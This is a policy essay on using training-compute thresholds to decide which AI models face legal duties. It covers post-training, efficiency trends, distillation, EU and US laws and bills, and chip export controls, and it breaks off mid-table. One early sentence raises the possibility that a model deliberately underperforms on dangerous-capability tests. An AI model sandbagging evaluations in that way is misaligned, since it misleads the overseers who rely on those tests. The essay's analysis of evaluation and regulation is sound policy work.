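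Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Tests measure dangerous capabilities more directly, but developers can't run them until they have a model to test. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the results, and testers can rarely prove that a capability is absent. A developer might also deliberately make a model perform worse on the tests, or the model might even deliberately underperform.

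Hooker and her critics therefore agree, despite their tone, that compute shouldn't decide which safeguards a model needs. They disagree mainly about the models that a filter misses. A false alarm only leads a developer to run some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model that falls under the threshold is never tested, so the second stage can't correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler knew of this problem but expected the connection between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That expectation depended partly on how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training.

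### Post-training since 2024

Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added just 1 percent to it. The most it added was 14 percent, except in a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they treated this as a reason to set the threshold lower rather than to count post-training compute.

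By 2025, the premise that training compute tracks dangerous capabilities was in doubt. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's low training compute to OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, estimates that without the methods behind early reasoning models, a developer would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to get the same scores on science and mathematics tests. At the recent growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, training compute takes about 19 months to increase tenfold. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments used for reinforcement learning.

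None of this shows what share of training compute now goes to reinforcement learning. Ho writes that developers publish too little about post-training compute to estimate even its trend. The 1 percent figure may still hold for some models, but a regulator can't assume that it does for the leading ones.

The choice of which operations to count now matters. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and 6 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The total is 10²⁶, but under Heim and Koessler's recommendation the figure would be 4 × 10²⁵, the same as if the developer had done no reinforcement learning.

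Adding the two together avoids this but has a weaker theoretical basis. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, the established scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, and there is no reason to expect an operation of reinforcement learning to add exactly as much ability as an operation of pre-training. Researchers have begun to plot similar curves for reinforcement learning, but that work is much newer.

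Another of their predictions has held up better. They doubted that post-training would let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. The tenfold gain in the first generation of reasoning models is only one order of magnitude, though later reasoning models may have gained more.

### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so the compute needed for any given ability falls. This is what researchers mean by growing algorithmic efficiency. If the requirement halves every eight months, then:

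compute needed after *t* months = compute needed today × (½)^(*t*/8)

At this rate, the training compute needed to match a given model halves three times in two years, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched by then with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10²⁵.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets, and fitted a scaling law in which the same number of parameters and tokens counts for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If it halves every 14 months, matching the 10²⁶ model two years later would take 3 × 10²⁵ operations; if it halves every 5 months, it would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴. They also found that growth in compute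 had contributed more to the progress of language models than better algorithms had.

Several estimates that seemed for a while to agree do not all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, lists the eight-month figure alongside a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an academic estimate of threefold a year. These imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, but the academic estimate concerns the operations needed to run models, not to train them.

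Newer work on training suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling faster. Ho now estimates that it falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he says his estimate might change from day to day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a higher figure in December 2025. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each of several levels of ability, and a weighted average of the trends gives a 60-fold fall each year.

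| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that matches a 10²⁶ model after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2026, low end | 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, 2026, high end | 50-fold | 4 × 10²² |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²² |

The range is so wide because there is little data. Companies conceal their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that efficiency improves about 240-million-fold a year.

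A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from such comparisons that training efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months falls within that range, although it probably understates progress for models that rely heavily on post-training.

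All these rates differ from another Epoch AI estimate, from September 2026, that the monetary cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That figure also reflects cheaper chips and competition that forces companies to cut their prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates these influences by using prices for models that anyone may download and run, for which competition is stronger, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves the academic estimate of threefold a year. If the eight-month halving is right, a regulator who applied the 13-fold figure to a threshold measured in operations would lower it much too fast.

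### Whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement saves every developer the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by retraining small models without particular innovations and measuring how much more compute they needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The earlier work by Ho and colleagues had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

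To look for the rest, they compared Transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer underlies almost all current language models, and the LSTM is an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

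Extended to the scale of 2023, these trends could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of the 2020 scaling law made up 88 percent of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. On this account, much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from a couple of old ones whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips.

The experiments were tiny, however. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, almost 14,000 times fewer than a model with 400 billion. Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, and that the experiments did not cover better data or post-training. Ho thinks better data may explain much of the recent progress, because models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute.

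If efficiency gains do depend on scale, the bottom rows of the table are the least reliable, because they assume that methods which save a large share of the compute in a large run would save the same share in a run thousands of times smaller. Developers with little compute would catch up more slowly than the headline rates suggest. Efficiency would also improve more slowly if the largest runs stopped growing, as they might under proposals to cap them.

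### Why equal compute can mean unequal risk

Even among models of the same year, several trends in AI development weaken the connection between training compute and danger.

Distillation can make a model more capable than its training compute suggests. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's capability for far less compute. DistilBERT, an early language model of this kind, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. Published estimates of a student's training compute usually leave out the teacher's. Epoch AI suspects that distillation helped the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months, on less training compute.

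In distillation, a student model generally inherits abilities its teacher already has, so the process does more to spread a danger than to create one. A compute threshold used as a first filter would catch the teacher, but the danger could still spread if the student circulates without being tested itself.

Extra inference also makes a model more capable after training. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If it succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Repeated attempts help most when someone can check each answer quickly. This is usually possible in software, because a program either runs as intended or fails. In biology, a single check may take weeks of laboratory work, so repeated attempts help much less.

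Making many attempts at a task takes little compute compared with training. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it produces. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a four-millionth of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ needed to train it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that heavy use of inference might allow a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to do what would otherwise require 10²⁶. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the hundredfold gain they imply is well beyond the tenfold gain of the early reasoning models.

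Developers also build models into larger systems, adding software that lets the models use tools, store notes and work alongside other models. Hooker objects that training compute describes a single model, whereas the harm comes from the whole system. Her objection has become more important as companies have turned from chatbots to agents. It also applies to any test that examines a model in isolation, as many capability tests do.

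Specialised biological models may never have needed much compute. According to Heim and Koessler, tools for tasks such as predicting protein structure generally take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. The quality of these tools' data matters more, and researchers have not established reliable scaling laws for them.

The 2023 US executive order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much, and Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds made sense in biology, because many laboratories could afford to train such models. Compute fails even as a first filter for biological models, because a threshold low enough to catch any of them also catches harmless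 research.

### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

Any threshold set in operations becomes outdated, but people who agree on this may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Suppose that training a model to give expert help with a weapon takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that the largest training run is also this size. The table shows what happens if the compute needed to train a model with a given ability halves every eight months while the largest run grows 4.3-fold a year.

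| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the dangerous ability | 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute used in the largest run | 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

After two years the two figures differ by a factor of about 150. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, the factor would be about 1,850.

A regulator who wants to keep covering every model with the known dangerous ability has to lower the threshold each year. To watch for abilities that no model has had before, a regulator should instead raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ does neither job well, because it misses newer, more efficient models that have the known ability and covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

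*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed different training compute thresholds. It projects the world's total AI computing power, assumes that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training models for release, and divides this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and two with more than 10²⁶. The paper forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

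A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. Kumar and Manning did not forecast the effect of a falling threshold, but it would cover more models than a fixed one. Their forecasts depend on developers continuing to divide compute among models as they did before 2024. The growth of post-training and Anthropic's recent preference for smaller training runs both make that doubtful.

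Hooker's remedy is to select the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests of ability. This would keep regulators' workload predictable and rely less on compute. But the threshold would rise as models improved. A model that was in the top tenth in 2026 because it could help with a weapon might be average by 2029, and would then escape scrutiny even though it was just as capable.

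Lowering the threshold burdens start-ups and universities that have never trained anything near the frontier. Falling chip prices add to the problem because more people can afford to train a model of a given size, even though the model is no more dangerous than before. Heim and Koessler see this burden as a reason to raise thresholds, but admit that society would then be accepting more risk.

The gap between the two lines also gives a rough idea of how much warning society has before new abilities spread. For a developer with a thousandth of the compute of today's largest run to match it, the compute required would have to halve about ten times. That takes almost seven years if it halves every eight months, and three years if efficiency improves tenfold a year. Distillation could shorten the wait, and efficiency gains that depend on scale would lengthen it. Pistillo and colleagues hope that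 society can use this time to understand new abilities and prepare defences against them.

A compute threshold may not need to fall as fast as training efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat that rate of improvement as an upper limit on how fast a regulator would have to lower the threshold, because the danger from a given ability can also shrink. For example, a model that can find a flaw in hospital software is much less of a threat once hospitals have fixed the flaw.

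## Compute thresholds that trigger legal duties

A compute threshold in law needs a number and a rule for which operations count towards it. Legislators must also decide what a developer above the number has to do, whether the developer can get out of those duties, and who may change the number. For general-purpose models, nearly every law and bill uses either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, so the other choices account for many of the differences in who has duties.

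### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and report the results of their safety tests. The order also covered anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. It did not exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but it only required developers to report, and the Commerce Secretary could revise the thresholds.

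No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the threshold, though that level exempted existing models while covering the next generation. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to exceed it in February 2025, but President Trump had already revoked the order on 20 January, his first day in office.

### The European presumption

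The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one. Developers of general-purpose models of any size must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A company that trained the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, using 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have all these duties in Europe. It would have had none under the American order unless it also acquired a very large cluster.

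A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This exemption depends on what other companies have built, so a dangerous model could later qualify just because better ones had appeared. The Commission can refuse the exemption.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or reach are comparable. This partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a measure, because officials could designate a distilled model that took little compute of its own, provided they found it first.

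The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new statute as algorithms and hardware improve, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

Many companies modify someone else's model instead of training their own from scratch. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out how much compute that was and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

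For the 400-billion-parameter model, the limit would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it and have no duties as its developer, although a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the main threshold. The rule spares the many businesses that adapt a model for their own customers. But it is based only on the compute used for a modification, not on the modification's effect. The researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat needed only $200 and one graphics chip.

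### Two tests in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in a different number format. It also counts the compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so heavy post-training can take a model over the threshold.

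Under the law, a developer that meets the compute test and also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that meets only the compute test has lighter duties, such as a less detailed transparency report. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford the paperwork but a poor measure of danger, since a company can train a very capable model before it has sold anything.

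New York's RAISE Act originally also required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute, and it covered distilled models separately. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, which Illinois's SB 315 matches. Removing the cost test makes the law slightly broader, but removing the distillation rule narrows it, because a student model below 10²⁶ operations can now fall outside the law even if it has most of its teacher's abilities.

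From 2027, California's Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to redefine the scope of SB 53, but only the legislature can change it. The legislature already has a reason to do so, because SB 53 probably did not require transparency reports for most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. Anthropic disclosed that training these models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training.

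The three laws mainly require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. A crude threshold does limited harm in laws like these three, because a developer caught by mistake only has to write some reports. It would do more harm in a law that made developers wait for permission to release a model.

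### The proposals of 2026

The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June proposes heavier duties and a lower compute threshold than those in the state laws. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers, publish a risk report at least every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage every year. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

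California's AB 1 would lower the threshold in SB 53 to 10²⁵ operations, according to Mowshowitz. It would also change the test for which companies face the strictest duties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that these duties would apply to developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside those companies. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. This would address the problem of laws that take effect only when a model goes on sale.

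The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. ArcaMax reports that it would require developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year to have a public safety framework. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft has never become a formal bill. In July, however, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of it into the FRONTIER Act.

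The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts developers into tiers by their finances over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs. It must publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it follows it.
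- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such costs. A licensed verification organisation must also assess whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill's rule for updating the threshold is odd because it only allows the figures to be raised. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review them at least every two years and set them to cover the models that pose catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking better algorithms into account. But if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls eightfold in two years. An Under Secretary who found that models of 2 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous would have to ask Congress for a new law.

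Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Either bill could delay a model for months if the definition covered it by mistake, so both need a more accurate definition than the state laws do.

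| | Training compute | Test of the developer's size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | None | Report to the government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, open to rebuttal | None | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the stricter duties | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the stricter duties | Publish a framework |
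| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework and audit; outside assessment in the top tier |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research | Tests, risk reports, independent evaluation |
| AB 1 | 10²⁵ | $100 million frontier research for the strictest duties | Risk assessment before internal use, embedded evaluators |

### How many models the thresholds will catch

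A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each compute level by the end of each year. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, beside Epoch AI's April 2025 count.

| | Counted, April 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | about 30 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
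| Above 10²⁶ | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ | none | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's own forecast, which the Center for Data Innovation cites, is that about 30 notable models will reach 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts are fairly close, and if both are right, a threshold that no model had reached in 2023 will cover a couple of hundred by 2030.

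Companies withhold the compute figures for many of their newest models, so it is hard to say whether the count in December 2026 matches the forecasts. The available evidence suggests somewhat slower growth at the top. Kumar and Manning's median forecast had two models above 10²⁷ by the end of this year, but the highest public estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is 9.4 × 10²⁶. Anthropic's smaller training runs also reduce the number of models above 10²⁶. Both facts are still consistent with the forecasts' intervals.

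Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90 percent intervals. This result is weaker support than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years.

The forecasts also don't directly measure a regulator's workload. Some of the models will never go on sale in Europe or the United States, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose models under the EU's law. But the forecasts leave out companies that take on duties by modifying a model, and the database behind them omits less notable models.

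There are far fewer companies than models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counted roughly five frontier laboratories in June, few enough that a government agency might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. A company can write one safety framework for all its models, so that duty grows little as it releases more of them. Testing and reporting duties that apply to each new model grow with the number of models, and an agency that had to approve every release would need staff in proportion to the number of releases.

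### Whether 10²⁵ would reach start-ups

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, and would therefore impose costs on small firms and independent developers that the largest laboratories could bear more easily.

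His ratio is right for GPT-6 Astra, which used 94 times the threshold. It is wrong for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, which used less than ten times 10²⁵ operations. A model's distance from the largest training run is also a poor measure of its danger. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer can now use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that needed 10²⁶ a year ago.

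Sacks is also right that a start-up could train a model above 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 30 percent of its top speed would need about 9.4 million hours to perform that many, which would cost about $19 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the final run accounts for 10 to 23 percent of research computing, as it did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the developer would spend roughly $80 million to $200 million in all, including experiments and other research.

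Anthropic's proposal, however, adds two financial tests to the compute threshold. A start-up that spent $200 million on research and had few customers would fall far below both and have no duties. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could soon, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator, and it is hardly like the independent developers Sacks warned about.

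The spending tests therefore remove most of his objection to Anthropic's framework. The objection still applies to the EU AI Act, which has no such test, so a small company with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must either comply or persuade the Commission that the model is less capable. AB 1 falls between the two. Its basic duties would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, and its strictest ones would start at $100 million of research spending, which a start-up with a single model of that size might well exceed.

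### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

Regulators could select models by capability tests alone, but they would have to wait until each model was trained. Transformer argued in 2024 that without a compute filter, the law would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that were obviously harmless. This would hurt start-ups more than a threshold would. The same essay rejected a model's number of users and its "demonstrated impact" as filters, because regulators can measure them only after release, when it may be too late.

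SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the cost of a training run as a second test. Cost is as easy to estimate in advance as compute, but chips get cheaper, so a fixed sum buys more operations each year. A $100 million threshold therefore rises in terms of compute without any official deciding to raise it, while the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that the law should regulate the company instead of the model. A company would have duties if its yearly spending on AI research and development reached a threshold, possibly $1 billion. The duties would cover how it manages risk as a whole, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models.

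The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for a threshold based on research spending. Such spending includes the experiments, data and reinforcement learning that a count of one training run can miss, whichever technique a company relies on. A company that spends $12 billion on research couldn't avoid the law by training a very good model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would also know which companies were covered before a dangerous model existed.

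A spending test has its own problems. A maker of driverless cars may spend $1 billion a year on AI without training a general-purpose model, so the law would need to define which research counts. Owners might divide a business among several companies to avoid the rule, although the FRONTIER Act addresses this by adding up the finances of all affiliates. The largest gap is that a small company could distil or steal a powerful model while spending almost nothing on research, and a rule for large companies wouldn't cover it.

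The last alternative still counts operations but ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. At the start of each quarter, a regulator could identify the largest model and cover every new model in the next three months that came within a factor of ten of its compute. Kumar and Manning expect this to cover about 15 new models a year, or only 6 to 8 if the factor is about three. The workload would be steady, but developers would need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies now treat as a trade secret. As with Hooker's index, older dangerous models would also drop out of coverage as larger models appeared.

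| | Accuracy | Timing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Crude, and worse each year | Before training | Very low |
| Capability tests | Best, if the tests are good | After training | High for each model |
| Cost of the training run | Crude; the threshold drifts upwards | Before training | Low |
| Company's research spending | Good for finding major developers; misses cheap copies | Before training | Low; accounts already exist |
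| Threshold relative to the largest run | Finds the largest new runs; drops older dangers | Before training, if rivals' figures are known | Low, but needs disclosure |

These methods work better together, in the two stages that Heim and Koessler recommend. Research spending now looks better for the first stage, with a low compute threshold to exclude companies that don't build general-purpose models. Anthropic's framework is close to this combination, and AB 1 would use it for its strictest duties.

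### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how much the choice of threshold matters. Alder is an established laboratory with $8 billion in annual revenue and $12 billion in annual research spending. Its methods are very efficient, and its best model, among the most capable in the world, took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Birch is a new company with rich investors. It earns only $10 million a year but spends $1.2 billion on research, and it has trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cedar is a small start-up that spends $90 million a year on research and has trained an unremarkable model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

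| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | No duties for its model | Must report | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties unless it rebuts the presumption |
| California, New York, Illinois | No duties | Lighter duties | No duties |
| Great American AI Act draft | No duties | Below the $500 million tier | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No duties | Below the tiers that need audits | No duties |
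| Anthropic's framework | Full duties | Full duties | No duties |
| AB 1 | Strictest duties | Strictest duties | Basic duties |
| Company rule at $1 billion of research | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest run (9.4 × 10²⁵) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Alder has the best model of the three and the most money, yet it has no duties under any of the three state laws. It would also have none under the FRONTIER Act's July text, even though its finances put it far inside the top tier, because the bill applies its compute test first. Birch has spent more than enough to face the FRONTIER Act's audits, but it avoids them because it hasn't earned $50 million in three years.

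Cedar is the kind of company Sacks has in mind, and most of the regimes leave it alone. In Europe it would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, since its model is well behind the best. But if Cedar had distilled its model from Alder's and kept most of that model's abilities, its compute and accounts would look the same, and only the EU AI Act and AB 1 would require it to look for the danger.

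## Controls on access to chips and cloud computing

Alder, Birch and Cedar already have their chips, and a compute threshold only determines what they must do once they use enough of them. An access control applies earlier, when a company tries to buy or rent chips, so it can stop the company from training any large model, whether or not that model is dangerous. For example, a hospital group in Shanghai that wants Nvidia's advanced chips to read X-rays needs an American export licence, just as a laboratory building a rival to Claude does.

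Governments may restrict access to chips and cloud computing to keep a rival state's AI industry, and through it the rival's armed forces, behind their own. They may also do so to stop anyone, including their own companies, from building dangerous systems without precautions. The American controls on AI chips serve the first aim almost exclusively.

### Where the two aims conflict

Wanting to hold back a rival gives a government no reason to restrict its own companies. No export rule would have kept OpenAI from getting the chips that ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

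The aims also conflict over whether to sell chips to a Chinese laboratory that accepts inspections and tests its models. A government should be willing to sell if its goal is safety, but should refuse, however careful the laboratory is, if its goal is denial. A laboratory that expects a refusal in any case gains nothing by letting inspectors in.

Denying chips to a rival can also make its work harder to monitor. Chips that a company buys from smugglers or a domestic manufacturer don't appear in the sales records of Nvidia or TSMC. A regulator worried about a reckless training run in China would therefore prefer that any such run use chips whose sales were recorded.

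The two aims sometimes coincide. Any safety agreement would be easier to negotiate with fewer frontier developers, and some advocates of pacing think America can slow down without falling behind because it leads in compute.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with chips such as the H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it within the limits. BIS changed the limits to cover these chips a year after the first controls. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,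 describes the target as China's ability to buy or make high-end chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (BIS, 2024).

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, went much further. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with few limits for close allies, quotas for most other countries and continued refusal for countries under an American arms embargo. In a new use of a compute threshold, exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had already published them.

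The framework came closer than any other American export rule to the second aim. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted certain safety and security conditions. But industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal also removed the control on model parameters, so export law no longer has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

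### The terms for China in late 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with the same top speed as the H100 but more memory. Until then BIS had reviewed such sales under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would normally refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. To qualify, an exporter must show that:

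- the sale won't delay any American customer's order;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau come to no more than half of shipments to American users;
- the buyer screens customers who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from the shipment.

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer will train. The testing rule had a fiscal purpose too, because chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing and would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

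Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then China had also restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

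| Who wants the compute | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|
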